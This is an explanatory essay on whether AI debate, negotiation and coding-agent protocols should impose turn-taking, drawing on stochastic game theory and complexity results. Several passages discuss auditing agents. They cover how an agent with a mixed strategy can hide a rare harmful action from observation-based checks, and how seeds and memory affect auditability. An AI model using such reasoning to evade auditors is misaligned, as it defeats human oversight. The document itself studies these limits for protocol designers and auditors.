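# Should protocols for interaction between AI systems impose turn-taking?

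## What does it mean for a protocol to impose turn-taking?

An interaction protocol is the set of rules that determine which agent may act when and what each agent sees before it acts. The agents may be language models arguing in front of a judge, programs that buy and sell for their owners, or coding assistants working on the same software. A protocol imposes turn-taking when it requires the agents to act one at a time, each seeing the earlier actions, instead of letting them act simultaneously.

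Debates between AI systems can be sequential or simultaneous. In the usual set-up, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over several rounds, and a human or machine judge decides between them. In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument from the same round before answering it. In a simultaneous debate, neither sees the other's argument until the next round. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the simultaneous form, with three turns for each debater, because earlier evidence showed that the sequential form can bias the judge towards the second speaker. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares the two forms on moral questions. In its synchronous version, the models give their verdicts independently and see one another's answers only if they disagree.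 In its round-robin version, each model sees all the verdicts given before its own. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, describes hybrid designs that use parallel phases for diversity and sequential phases for convergence, but are more complicated to orchestrate.

A negotiation can also run with or without turns. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent can alternate offers, each responding to the last. Or each can send one sealed price to a platform, which closes the deal if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Similarly, two coding agents repairing the same program can pass one working copy back and forth, so that each starts from the other's finished edit. They can also work on separate copies at the same time and merge them afterwards, but they may rewrite the same function in incompatible ways.

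### Stochastic games, with turns and without

Game theorists model such interactions as stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) defines the two-player version. The game has a finite set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a transition function δ. In each stage, the players know the current state s, Player 1 picks an action a, and Player 2 picks an action b. The next state is then drawn at random with probabilities given by δ(s, a, b). In a debate, the state would be the transcript so far, and the actions would be the arguments a debater could make next.

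An objective then assigns each run of play a payoff between 0 and 1, which Player 1 tries to raise and Player 2 tries to lower. The payoff may be 1 if play ever reaches a target state and 0 otherwise. It may also be the long-run average of the rewards, or a discounted sum, (1 − λ)(r₀ + λr₁ + λ²r₂ + …), where a factor λ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A strategy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given the history so far. A pure strategy always gives one action probability 1, while a mixed strategy may spread the probability over several. A stationary strategy depends only on the current state.

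Asadi and Chatterjee's games are concurrent because both players choose "simultaneously and independently" in every stage. A turn-based game is the special case in which each state belongs to one player. In *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, Parker divides the states among the players, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action its owner takes. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) uses the same idea for many players, where each state has a single controller whose action determines both the transition and every player's reward.

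*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) gives an example with a train and a gate controller at a railway crossing. When the train is outside the gate, it chooses whether to stay there or request entry. If it requests entry, the controller chooses whether to grant, deny or delay the request. If granted permission, the train chooses whether to enter or give the permission up. While the train is in the gate, the controller chooses whether to reopen the gate to new requests. A turn-based game needs one chooser in each state, who knows everything done so far. The players need not strictly alternate, since the train can choose to stay outside for many stages in a row.

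An asynchronous system has no common stages and no fixed order of turns. In the asynchronous setting of *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023), messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive, and a scheduler determines which message arrives next and which player acts next. It is guaranteed only that every message eventually arrives and that every player who wants to move eventually can. Alur and colleagues model the scheduler as another player, under a fairness condition that prevents it from passing over anyone forever. Just one agent may be acting at any instant, as in a turn-based game, but no agent knows when its next turn will come or, in general, how often the others have moved since its last one. An agent that receives nothing also cannot tell whether the other side sent nothing or its message is still on the way.

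That ambiguity reduces the share of deviating agents a protocol can tolerate. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* proves that with synchronous rounds, a group of agents can replace a trusted mediator with messages among themselves and keep the same equilibria, so long as any coalition that might deviate makes up less than a third of the group. In the asynchronous case, the limit falls to a quarter. The paper also recounts a trick from online second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. A seller who watches the bids come in can wait for a new highest bid and immediately place a fake one just below it, which raises the price at no cost. If all the bids arrived together, the seller would have to guess how high to set the fake bid. Markets and the internet are asynchronous in practice, so a designer who wants simultaneous moves has to impose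 them, just as one who wants turns does.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the smallest game in which turns matter. *Dicey Games* (2026) presents it with two players, Ada and the Devil, who say "Heads" or "Tails" at the same time. Ada wins if their calls match, and otherwise the Devil wins. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss.

If Ada always says Heads, a Devil who knows her habits says Tails and she never wins. Suppose instead that she says Heads with probability p. She wins with probability p if the Devil says Heads and 1 − p if he says Tails, so she can guarantee only the smaller of the two, which is largest at p = 1/2. If she tosses a fair coin, she wins half the time whatever the Devil does, and he can hold her to half by tossing one too. So 1/2 is the value of the game, which is the payoff that one side can guarantee, up to any small error, and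 that the other side can hold it to.

The two coin tosses also form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Nash equilibrium matters more in general-sum games, where the players' interests partly agree, as when a buyer and a seller would both rather trade than walk away. A general-sum game may not have a single value in the zero-sum sense, and it may have several equilibria with quite different payoffs for the players.

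If Ada has to show her coin first, the Devil looks at it, says the opposite, and she loses every time. Choosing by coin toss no longer helps her, because he sees the result before he calls. If the Devil has to go first, she wins every time. The payoffs for each pair of calls are the same in every version, but the game is worth 0 to Ada if the Devil sees her call, 1/2 if neither sees the other's, and 1 if she sees his.

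As a stochastic game, the simultaneous version needs only start, win and loss states. The turn-based version needs two more, "Ada has shown Heads" and "Ada has shown Tails", and the Devil chooses in both. He knows which state he is in, so he knows which side she showed. The textbook definition of a turn-based game therefore sets the order of play and also lets the second player know the first player's move.

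### Order, visibility and exclusive access

People usually use "taking turns" to cover three rules that a designer can adopt separately. The first is order, which means the agents act in a fixed sequence. The second is visibility, which means each agent can see the previous move before choosing its own. The third is exclusive access, which means only one agent at a time can change something they share, such as a file or a database.

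Chess has order, visibility and exclusive access, which is perhaps why the three are easy to confuse. Card players who go round the table laying a card face down have a fixed order, but they can't see what the others played. A group chat has visibility but no order if anyone can post at any time and everyone reads each post as it appears. Two coding agents that must each take a lock before writing to a shared file have exclusive access, but either can go first, and neither has to read what the other wrote.

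Order alone does not change the strategy of a game. Suppose Ada places her coin under a cup, the Devil makes his call, and then the cup comes off. He moves after her, but he still knows nothing about her choice, just as when they called out together. Any plan open to him is still just a probability of saying Heads, and each pair of calls still leads to the same payoffs. The two games therefore have the same strategies and payoffs, and so the same value and equilibria. Ada's covered coin is a sealed move, which a player fixes before seeing the other side's choice and reveals afterwards. The same argument applies to any number of agents and rounds, provided that the seal holds and the moves in each round take effect together once everyone has chosen.

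Visibility, on the other hand, can change a game that has no turns. Alur and colleagues describe a process that sets a variable x while its environment sets a variable y in the same step. In one version, the environment chooses y independently of x's new value. In the other, it can let y depend on that value. The two versions have the same possible runs, but only in the second does the environment have a strategy that keeps x and y equal forever. It is then in the same position as the Devil when Ada has to show her coin, even though both sides formally move in a single step. A protocol described as simultaneous can leak information in the same way, for instance if one agent's message reaches the other while the other is still composing.

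The simplicity of turn-based games comes from visibility too. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) treats randomness as an abstraction for missing information: if a player picks between two actions with equal odds, the others cannot know which one is coming. In two-player zero-sum turn-based games with a win-or-lose outcome, players do just as well with pure strategies as with mixed ones, but this is not true of concurrent games. Similar problems appear in turn-based games with imperfect information, where players still move in order but cannot see everything. A designer who makes agents alternate but hides their moves from each other should therefore expect the same difficulties as in a simultaneous game.

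### The two models in PettingZoo

Software for training several AI agents together also has to specify when each agent acts. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020) presents a Python library of environments for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and reward in a shared world. Most earlier libraries followed the partially observable stochastic game, in which each agent may see only part of the state. All agents submit their actions together, then receive their observations and rewards together. PettingZoo is instead based on what Terry and colleagues call the Agent Environment Cycle, in which one agent receives its observation and acts, rewards are given out, and the game determines who acts next.

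*PettingZoo* proves that each model can simulate the other. It converts an all-at-once game with N agents into a one-at-a-time game by adding a slot to the state for each agent's action. Each agent in turn writes its action into its own slot. Observations leave out the slots, so later agents can't see what earlier ones wrote. After N such steps, an "environment" step reads all the slots, moves the world forward and assigns the rewards. Together, these N + 1 steps give the same state probabilities, observations and total rewards as one step of the original game. The paper's example is a card game in which players lay their cards face down one after another and then reveal them together, as in the covered coin example but with more players.

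The proof in the other direction records in the state whose turn it is and ignores the other agents' actions. This works for any order of play, but the resulting game is concurrent only in form, because just one agent's choice matters at each step.

A programmer usually wants a stronger conversion, which combines a whole round of turns into a single joint step. This works only for some environments. According to PettingZoo's documentation, any parallel environment converts efficiently into a turn-taking one, but the opposite conversion requires that the environment step through every live agent in order and not update the agents' observations until the end of the cycle. An environment that shows Bob what Alice has just done fails the second condition, and no repackaging will make it simultaneous.

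Terry and colleagues preferred turns partly because they avoid a kind of bug in which actions take effect in sequence but, by accident, agents choose without seeing the earlier ones. Suppose Alice and Bob both try to step onto the same square. The software collects both choices at once, then carries them out in list order, with Alice first. Alice gets the square, and Bob's move is based on information that is out of date by the time it is carried out. The designer thinks the game is simultaneous, but its outcome depends on a list order that nobody meant to be part of the rules.

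Terry and colleagues found such a race condition in *Cleanup*, a popular environment in which agents fire beams to clean a polluted river. A beam stops at the first dirty tile it meets. If one agent's beam clears the near tile, the beam that fires next can pass over it and clean the far tile; with the firing order reversed, the far tile stays dirty. Swapping the agents' labels therefore changes what happens to the river, even when their positions and choices stay the same. Nobody had noticed this for years. The agents chose without seeing each other's moves, but the moves took effect one after another. PettingZoo's remedy is to give each agent a fresh observation just before it acts, so that it can see the effects of earlier moves. Resolving the beams jointly would also have worked and would have kept the game simultaneous, though Terry and colleagues stress how hard it is in practice to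 make every tie-break unbiased.

### The argument for imposing turns

The argument in favour of turns rests largely on how hard it is to work out what agents can achieve under a given protocol. Computer scientists measure such difficulty by how the work grows with the length of the problem's description. A handful of classes recur:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.
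- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked quickly, even if finding the proof is slow.
- coNP contains the problems for which every "no" has such a proof.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems solvable in exponential time, 2 to the power of a polynomial in the input length.

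P lies inside both NP and coNP, both of which lie inside PSPACE, and PSPACE lies inside EXP. For a problem in NP ∩ coNP, a yes or a no answer comes with a short certificate that a sceptic can check.

Supporters of turns would argue that the designer of a debate or an agent marketplace, unlike an economist studying an existing market, picks the rules, and might as well pick ones under which somebody can establish in advance what the agents can bring about. Suppose the worry is that an agent could force the system into some bad state, such as one in which a password has leaked, no matter what the others do. For a turn-based game, the calculation is simple to describe. The bad state starts with the number 1 and every other state with 0. Each state's number is then repeatedly updated to the expected number at the next state, assuming that the suspect agent picks the action with the highest expected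 number in the states it controls and its opponent picks the lowest in the states it controls. As Parker explains, the numbers converge to the true probabilities of reaching the bad state under optimal play, and the calculation yields optimal strategies that are pure and stationary, so an auditor can write one down as a table with a single action per state.

In a concurrent game, each update requires solving a small matrix game, such as matching pennies, at every state. The optimal strategies are mixed, meaning that the agent draws its actions at random from a distribution. If an auditor watches such an agent behave well a hundred times, its strategy may still include a harmful action that has not been drawn yet.

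On this view, turns also make the system easier to build and debug. Terry and colleagues point out that game code nearly always updates agents one at a time, so a turn-based model matches how the code runs. It also makes clear which step produced which reward. In *pursuit*, an environment where agents chase randomly moving targets, the targets moved after the pursuers but before the software assigned rewards, so the rewards depended partly on the targets' random moves. Removing this randomness from the rewards raised the average total reward by about 22% with one learning algorithm and 16% with another. That result comes from one environment, and the improvement did not require the pursuers to take turns with each other.

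Recent results have weakened the mathematical half of the argument for turn-taking. The threshold question for turn-based games, whether a player can reach a target with at least a given probability, has long been known to be in NP ∩ coNP, while concurrent games, in which players move simultaneously, looked clearly harder. In October 2026 Soleymani, in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions*, gave an algorithm running in slightly more than polynomial time that solves turn-based games exactly and approximates the values of discounted concurrent games. A month later Asadi and Chatterjee proved that deciding whether the value of a concurrent game lies clearly above or clearly below a threshold is also in NP ∩ coNP. Turn-based games still have simpler strategies, but their computational advantage is smaller than supporters could have claimed a year earlier.

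Turn-based models can also be unrealistic. Parker reports case studies from robotics, computer security and communication protocols in which a concurrent model was feasible to build and solve, and turn-based models of the same systems proved deficient. Supporters of turn-taking reply that the system should be changed to fit the turn-based model, which is the core of their position. Whether that change is worthwhile depends on what the agents lose when their moves become visible. If a seller's agent must name its price first, or a debater must commit to a line of argument before its opponent replies, the other side can use that information when choosing its response.

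## What can be guaranteed about a turn-based game that fails for a simultaneous one?

If two players take turns, nothing depends on chance and every play ends in a win for one of them, then one player can force a win. For games of bounded length, the argument goes back to Ernst Zermelo, who analysed chess in 1913. It works backwards from the final positions, where the winner is known. A position is marked as a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position already marked as that player's win. Otherwise, every move leads to a win for the opponent, so the position is marked as the opponent's win. This marks every position, including the first. The player marked as the winner there needs only a pure strategy, which is to keep moving to positions marked as that player's wins.

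In 1975 the logician Donald Martin proved the same for infinite play whenever the winning condition is a Borel set of plays. Borel sets are built from events that finitely many moves settle, by taking complements and countable unions. "The password never leaks" and "every request eventually gets an answer" both qualify, as does nearly anything a designer would write into a specification.

### Two meanings of "determined"

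A game is determined in the strong sense if one side has a pure strategy that wins against everything the other side can do. Matching pennies is not determined in this sense, because neither player has a call that always wins. In the other sense, which is usually more useful, a zero-sum game is determined if it has a value in mixed strategies, as matching pennies does. The common claim that simultaneous games are "not determined" is therefore false in this second sense.

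Simultaneous zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions have a value under all the usual payoffs. Shapley proved this for discounted payoffs in 1953, and Hugh Everett proved it in 1957 for a class that includes games of reaching a target. Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved it for long-run averages in 1981, and Martin for all Borel winning conditions in 1998. According to Chatterjee and Henzinger's *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, Martin derived the 1998 theorem from the 1975 one by converting each simultaneous game into a larger turn-based game without chance.

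Taking turns does not guarantee the strong kind of determinacy if the game involves chance. In backgammon, for example, neither player can force a win against every possible run of the dice. Turn-based games with chance and simultaneous games both have a value, but in general neither kind has a sure winner. They differ in the strategies that achieve the value.

### One action per state

In a finite turn-based game, both players have optimal strategies that are pure and stationary if the payoff is the probability of reaching a target, a discounted sum or a long-run average. The discounted case shows why. Write v(s) for the value of the game from state s, r(s, a) for the reward from action a, and δ(s, a)(t) for the probability that the next state is t. In a state where Player 1 chooses,

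v(s) = max over a of [ (1 − λ) r(s, a) + λ Σₜ δ(s, a)(t) v(t) ],

and in Player 2's states a minimum replaces the maximum.

Suppose a guess at the values is off by at most d in any state. Putting the guess into the right-hand side gives new values that are off by at most λd, because λ multiplies the future values and taking the maximum or minimum of a list cannot enlarge its biggest error. Repeating this step shrinks the error toward zero, so exactly one set of values solves the equations.

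Suppose Player 1 chooses, in each of her states, an action that attains the maximum. Whatever Player 2 does, the expected sum of the rewards she has collected so far and the discounted value of the state she has reached never drops below v(s). After n stages the second term carries a factor λⁿ, which tends to zero, so her expected total reward is at least v(s). Player 2 can keep it to at most v(s) by always choosing a minimising action. These strategies are pure because a single action attains the maximum or minimum of a finite list, and stationary because the equation doesn't depend on the history.

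If both players choose at once, the value of a small matrix game replaces the maximum. The error still shrinks by a factor λ at each step, which is the central idea in Shapley's theorem. So the optimal strategies are still stationary, though they may have to be mixed.

Simultaneous games lose more guarantees without discounting. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen, 2015) lists which simultaneous games still have stationary optimal strategies, and the table below combines that list with the results for long-run averages.

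| Player's aim | With turns | With simultaneous moves |
|---|---|---|
| A high discounted payoff | Optimal strategy, pure and stationary | Optimal strategy, stationary but possibly mixed |
| Staying out of a bad state | Optimal strategy, pure and stationary | Optimal strategy, stationary but possibly mixed |
| Reaching a target | Optimal strategy, pure and stationary | Stationary mixed strategies arbitrarily close to the value; perhaps no optimal one |
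| A high long-run average | Optimal strategy, pure and stationary | Strategies arbitrarily close to the value, which may depend on the whole history |

Some goals require memory even when agents take turns. An agent that must keep returning to two different rooms from the same hallway has to remember which it visited last or else choose at random. For the broad class of goals in Chatterjee and Henzinger's survey, though, a pure strategy with finite memory is enough in any finite turn-based game.

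An auditor can read the table for a pure stationary strategy and check each action in a log against it. Once one player's table is fixed, the game becomes a one-player problem, so the auditor can also calculate the worst any opponent could do.

I would not lean on this too heavily in practice.

The table has one row for each state, so in a debate, where the state is the whole transcript, it would be too large to print. The theorem also guarantees only that some best strategy is a table. A deployed language model that samples its words still plays a mixed strategy, with or without turns. Turn-taking more reliably helps with worst-case analysis, because an auditor looking for the most harm an agent could force in a turn-based game need only consider strategies that are tables.

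### Hide-or-run

*Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) describes a snowball fight in which one player has no best strategy. A runner hiding behind a small hill wants to get home, and a thrower has a single snowball. In each round, the runner hides or runs and the thrower simultaneously waits or throws.

- If the runner runs and the thrower waits, the runner gets home.
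- If the runner runs and the thrower throws, the snowball hits and the runner loses.
- If the runner hides and the thrower throws, the snowball is gone and the runner can walk home.
- If the runner hides and the thrower waits, they play another round.

Suppose the runner runs with probability ε in every round. If the thrower never throws, the runner eventually runs and gets home. If the thrower throws, the snowball hits only if the runner runs in that same round, which has probability at most ε. The runner therefore gets home with probability at least 1 − ε whatever the thrower does, and the value of the game is 1.

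However, no strategy attains 1. A runner who never runs stays behind the hill for as long as the thrower waits. Any other strategy has a first round in which the runner might run, and a thrower who knows the strategy can throw in that round.

A runner who accepts less risk needs more time. Against a thrower who keeps waiting, a 1% risk means 100 rounds on average, and a one-in-a-million risk means a million. De Alfaro and colleagues show that in games like this, no single bound on the expected time holds for every level of risk. The problem is much milder when Ada repeats matching pennies until she wins once. She can't be certain of winning by any particular round, but with a fair coin she eventually wins with probability 1, and the chance that she hasn't won after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. In finite turn-based games, a player who can get arbitrarily close to probability 1 of reaching a target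 can also reach it with probability 1.

In his doctoral thesis, *Concurrent two-player antagonistic games on graphs*, Bordais (2023) traces missing optimal strategies to "definitive mistakes", choices that can permanently give away some of the value. Running is such a choice because it risks a drop in value from 1 to 0, but a runner facing a patient thrower cannot get home without it. In the finite turn-based games he considers, a player can secure the full value without making a definitive mistake.

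Imposing turns on hide-or-run would give the players pure optimal strategies that an auditor could read, but these would be strategies for a different game, in which the order of turns decides who wins. A runner who sees the thrower's choice first can hide from a throw and run during a wait, and so always gets home. If the thrower sees the runner's choice first, the runner never gets home.

In the simultaneous version, an auditor who only watches can easily miss the action that matters, running, because it is rare. A player who runs with probability ε = 0.001 in each round will get through 100 rounds without running about 90% of the time. To rule out a probability of ε or more with 95% confidence, the auditor needs to see roughly 3/ε rounds without a single run, here about 3,000.

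Access to the source of randomness helps far more. If the agent declares its probabilities and draws from a generator whose seed the auditor holds, the auditor can replay every choice exactly, as with a pure strategy. The seed must stay hidden from the opponent until the game ends, because a thrower who had it could work out when to throw.

### The Big Match

Dean Gillette introduced the Big Match in 1957. In each stage, a picker chooses 0 or 1 and a predictor simultaneously guesses the choice. The predictor earns a point for each correct guess until the first time they guess 1, after which no later choices matter. If that guess is right, the predictor earns a point in every later stage, and if it is wrong, they earn no more points. The payoff is the long-run average of the points.

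The value is 1/2. The picker can keep the predictor to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin at every stage. The predictor's task is harder, because a plan that ignores the picker's past choices cannot guarantee a payoff above zero. Suppose that the predictor's probabilities depend only on the stage number. The probability that the first guess of 1 comes after stage n shrinks to zero as n grows, so the picker can choose an n that makes it less than ε, then pick 0 through stage n and 1 afterwards. If the predictor guesses 1 in the first phase, the guess is wrong and freezes the payoff at zero. Otherwise, the predictor keeps guessing 0 in the second phase and is wrong every time, unless it guesses 1 there, which happens with probability below ε. The average payoff is therefore at most ε.

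In 1968, David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a strategy that works. In the version given in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019), the predictor keeps a running score m, correct guesses minus wrong ones, and guesses 1 with probability 1/(m + M + 1)², where M is a fixed whole number. With M = 10, this probability starts at 1/121, falls to 1/400 when the predictor is nine ahead, and rises to certainty when the predictor is ten behind. The predictor gains points if the picker often picks 0, while frequent 1s lower the score and make the predictor more likely to guess 1 just when that guess is likely to be right. With a large enough M, the predictor can guarantee a payoff as close to 1/2 as desired.

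The score has no upper limit, so this strategy needs unbounded memory. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) shows that if the opponent can see the predictor's memory, no finite memory guarantees more than zero in long games. A memory whose number of states grows with the logarithm of the number of stages is enough for near-optimal play in every finite stochastic game. Earlier work by the same three researchers showed that a finite memory can be enough for near-optimal play in the Big Match if the player keeps it private, updates it at random and knows the stage number.

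An auditor of such an agent has to replay the history as well as look up the current state. This is easy with Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy, since anyone with the log can recompute the score. An agent that relies on a small private memory is harder to audit, because the auditor needs to read its notes and the guarantee fails if the opponent sees them too.

Much of this difficulty comes from the infinite horizon and from an opponent who can adapt. With a discount factor λ, the predictor's optimal strategy is to guess 1 with constant probability (1 − λ)/(2 − λ), which is 1/101 for λ = 0.99. This guarantees exactly 1/2. A known final stage also helps, since the predictor then needs to know only the number of stages left. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) shows that a two-state machine whose guesses don't depend on the picker's choices can be enough against a picker with a fixed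 mixture. The predictor can toss one coin at the start, then guess 1 immediately on heads or 0 forever on tails. If the picker picks 1 with probability y, the predictor's expected payoff is y/2 + (1 − y)/2 = 1/2.

### Dante in Purgatory

In hide-or-run, the runner chooses the small probability. But Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen, in *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience* (2009), link several copies of that game together, and the probabilities become extremely small. Dante starts on the first of seven terraces. Each day Lucifer hides a penny heads up or tails up, and Dante guesses which. A correct guess takes him up one terrace, or into Paradise from the seventh. If he wrongly guesses heads, he goes back to the first terrace. If he wrongly guesses tails, he is lost forever.

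Again the value is 1. Suppose that Dante wants at least a 3/4 chance of Paradise and always uses the same probabilities on a given terrace. Lucifer can hide heads on every terrace up to some terrace i and tails on all those above it. Each attempt from the bottom then ends in one of three ways: Dante is lost if he guesses tails too early, he gets through if he guesses tails on every terrace above i, and otherwise he starts again. For a 3/4 chance overall, getting through must be at least three times as likely as getting lost. Writing pᵢ for his probability of guessing tails on terrace i, he therefore needs

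pᵢ ≤ (1/3) · pᵢ₊₁ · pᵢ₊₂ · … · p₇.

On the seventh terrace, p₇ can be at most 1/4. That limits p₆ to 1/12, p₅ to 1/144 and p₄ to 1/20,736. The exponent of 1/12 keeps doubling with each terrace down, so the limit on the first terrace is (1/12)³², or about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. The paper gives 3.4 × 10⁻³⁴, apparently an arithmetic error. With n terraces and a permitted failure probability ε below 1/2, the bound on p₁ is (ε²/(1 − ε)) to the power 2ⁿ⁻², which is doubly exponentially small in n.

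Hansen and colleagues prove that a history-dependent strategy, which lets Dante adapt to Lucifer's behaviour, must also use a probability that small somewhere to achieve the same guarantee. Such a strategy must also be slow, and they calculate that Lucifer can keep Dante in Purgatory for an expected 10²⁵ years or so. Chatterjee and colleagues constructed a variant, the Purgatory Duel, in which a fair coin decides before each attempt who is escaping and who is guarding, and both players need doubly exponentially small probabilities. In discounted games, exponentially small probabilities are enough.

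An auditor can't check this by sampling, since no one will ever observe an event with probability 10⁻³⁵. Even writing the strategy down is hard. *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen, 2018) puts the precision needed for a better than 90% chance in the seven-terrace game at roughly 64 decimal digits. Checking the random source is not easy either, because a common method of drawing random numbers on a computer works in steps of 2⁻⁵³, about 10⁻¹⁶, which is too coarse for the first two terraces.

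The same numbers make the threat less worrying. An attacker in Dante's position can win with probability close to 1, but only over a period far longer than the age of the universe. If he tosses a fair coin each day instead, he wins in the first week with probability 1/128. An auditor of a system that will run for a week should compute the value of the week-long game, because the infinite game's value of 1 gives almost no information about it.

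### Simultaneous choices that keep the guarantees

All three examples contain a local choice in which each player wants to know the other's move, but not every simultaneous choice is like that. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021), in *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games*, look at the table of outcomes at each state, where one player chooses the row and the other the column. They call a table determined if, for every way of labelling each outcome as a win for one player or the other, either some row contains only wins for the row player or some column contains only wins for the column player.

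One of their examples amounts to a veto procedure. Two agents each strike out one of three options, x, y and z, at the same time. If they strike different options, the remaining one is chosen. If they strike the same one, a default rule picks between the other two.

| | Column player strikes y | Column player strikes z | Column player strikes x |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player strikes y** | x | x | z |
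| **Row player strikes z** | x | y | y |
| **Row player strikes x** | z | y | z |

If only one option is bad for the row player, the row player can strike it and guarantee a good one. If only one is good for the row player, the column player can strike it, so the row player gets a bad one. Otherwise the options are all good or all bad for the row player, and neither player can change that. The table is therefore determined, even though both agents choose at the same time. Matching pennies and the table in hide-or-run are not determined.

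Bordais and colleagues prove that a game whose tables are all determined behaves like the turn-based game in which one player moves first at every state, and it doesn't matter which player. If the game has no chance, one side has a pure winning strategy for any Borel condition. If it does, both sides have pure optimal strategies, which can be stationary for targets and many other conditions. The auditor therefore has a readable table again, and no one has to wait for a turn. This condition can't be loosened, because for any table that is not determined, there is a game in which that table is the only real choice and neither side has a pure winning strategy. A designer can check a small table by hand, since three outcomes allow only eight labellings.

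Bordais's thesis turns this into a general method, which is to pick a property that turn-based games have, find the tables that preserve it in simple games, and prove that any game built from those tables has it too. The property can be weaker than having pure strategies. Bordais is particularly interested in tables that guarantee optimal stationary strategies, which may be mixed. Flipping a fair coin each round is such a strategy in repeated matching pennies, but hide-or-run has no optimal stationary strategy.

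This reply is useful to a designer who wants simultaneous moves for speed, or because no natural order exists, but less useful to one who wants them for secrecy. In a zero-sum game built from determined tables, seeing the other side's move first does not improve what a player can guarantee, so hiding the move has no benefit. If hiding a move does change what the players can guarantee, at least one table in the game is not determined.

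## How much harder is a simultaneous game to solve?

Suppose an auditor models a protocol as a two-player zero-sum game whose value is the probability that one agent can force a password leak. The auditor may want to know exactly whether the value reaches a threshold such as 1%, in which case 0.99999% counts as a no. Or the auditor may need only an estimate to within a small error, or may want a strategy that achieves the value, because it shows how the attack works. These three tasks have turned out to be about equally hard in turn-based games, but their difficulty differs a great deal in simultaneous games. Results from autumn 2026 changed what is known about the difficulty of each task in simultaneous games, by a different amount for each.

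Some further labels help in comparing them:

- Quasi-polynomial time is slightly more than polynomial, such as 2 to the power of a polynomial in the logarithm of the input length.
- An NP oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers any question in NP in one step.
- TFNP contains search problems that always have a solution, and for which a computer can quickly check a proposed one.
- ∃ℝ contains the problems that come down to asking whether any real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. In co-∃ℝ, the "no" answers come down to such a question. Both classes lie inside PSPACE.
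- SQRT-SUM asks whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers stays below a given bound.
- PosSLP asks whether a number is positive, given only a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications that produces it.

| Game and task | Before autumn 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-based: threshold, estimate or optimal strategy | NP ∩ coNP for the threshold; no polynomial algorithm for any of them | Polynomial time |
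| Simultaneous, discounted: estimate | Polynomial time for a fixed discount factor; TFNP for one written in binary | Polynomial time in both cases |
| Simultaneous, undiscounted: estimate | TFNP with an NP oracle | TFNP; NP ∩ coNP for the yes-or-no version |
| Simultaneous, undiscounted: exact threshold | PSPACE; at least as hard as SQRT-SUM | ∃ℝ ∩ co-∃ℝ; at least as hard as PosSLP |
| Simultaneous, reaching a target: near-optimal strategy | Short to write, but checking it took an NP oracle | Short to write, and quick to check with the right bounds attached |
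| Simultaneous, long-run average: near-optimal strategy | May need unlimited memory | No change |

### Turn-based games

Anne Condon showed in 1992 that the threshold question for turn-based games is in NP ∩ coNP. The certificate is one player's table of actions. To check whether an attacker can leak the password with probability at least 1%, an auditor takes a table for the attacker and uses linear programming to find the best defence against it in polynomial time. If the attacker still succeeds with probability at least 1%, the answer is yes. A table for the defender proves in the same way that the answer is no.

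An estimate with enough digits also answers the exact question. When both players follow tables, the value solves a system of linear equations, so it is a fraction whose numerator and denominator have at most polynomially many digits. Such a fraction can't be extremely close to the threshold without equaling it.

The difficulty was finding the best table. With 50 states and two actions in each, there are 2⁵⁰ tables, about 10¹⁵, and no known algorithm always found the best one in polynomial time.

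In October 2026, OpenAI released a quasi-polynomial algorithm that finds every state from which Player 1 can secure a non-negative long-run average. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of papers that an unreleased OpenAI model produced, lists it in a family of results on mean-payoff (long-run average), stochastic and parity games. The algorithm takes 2^O((log(L + 2))²) bit operations, where L is the length of the input. If the hidden constant were 1, an input of 1,000 bits would need about 2⁹⁹ operations, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for an exponential algorithm. 2⁹⁹ is roughly L¹⁰ here, but the exponent grows with the input, to about 20 for a million bits.

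Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, followed in November with a strongly polynomial algorithm for games with a fixed number k of random positions. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains the weaker standard that linear programming had met until then, under which an algorithm may perform more arithmetic operations when the input numbers are longer, in addition to each operation taking longer. A strongly polynomial algorithm must keep to the same limit on operations whether a reward is 3 or a number with a thousand digits. This matters for games because the usual way to compute a long-run average uses discount factors very close to 1, which are long numbers.

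Lu and colleagues start with discounted games that have no random positions. Their algorithm keeps a table for each player and calculates what each table guarantees. The true values lie between these two guarantees, and each round of improvement at least halves the largest gap between them. The possible non-zero gaps fall into a limited number of size ranges, so after polynomially many rounds the gap must be zero and both tables are optimal.

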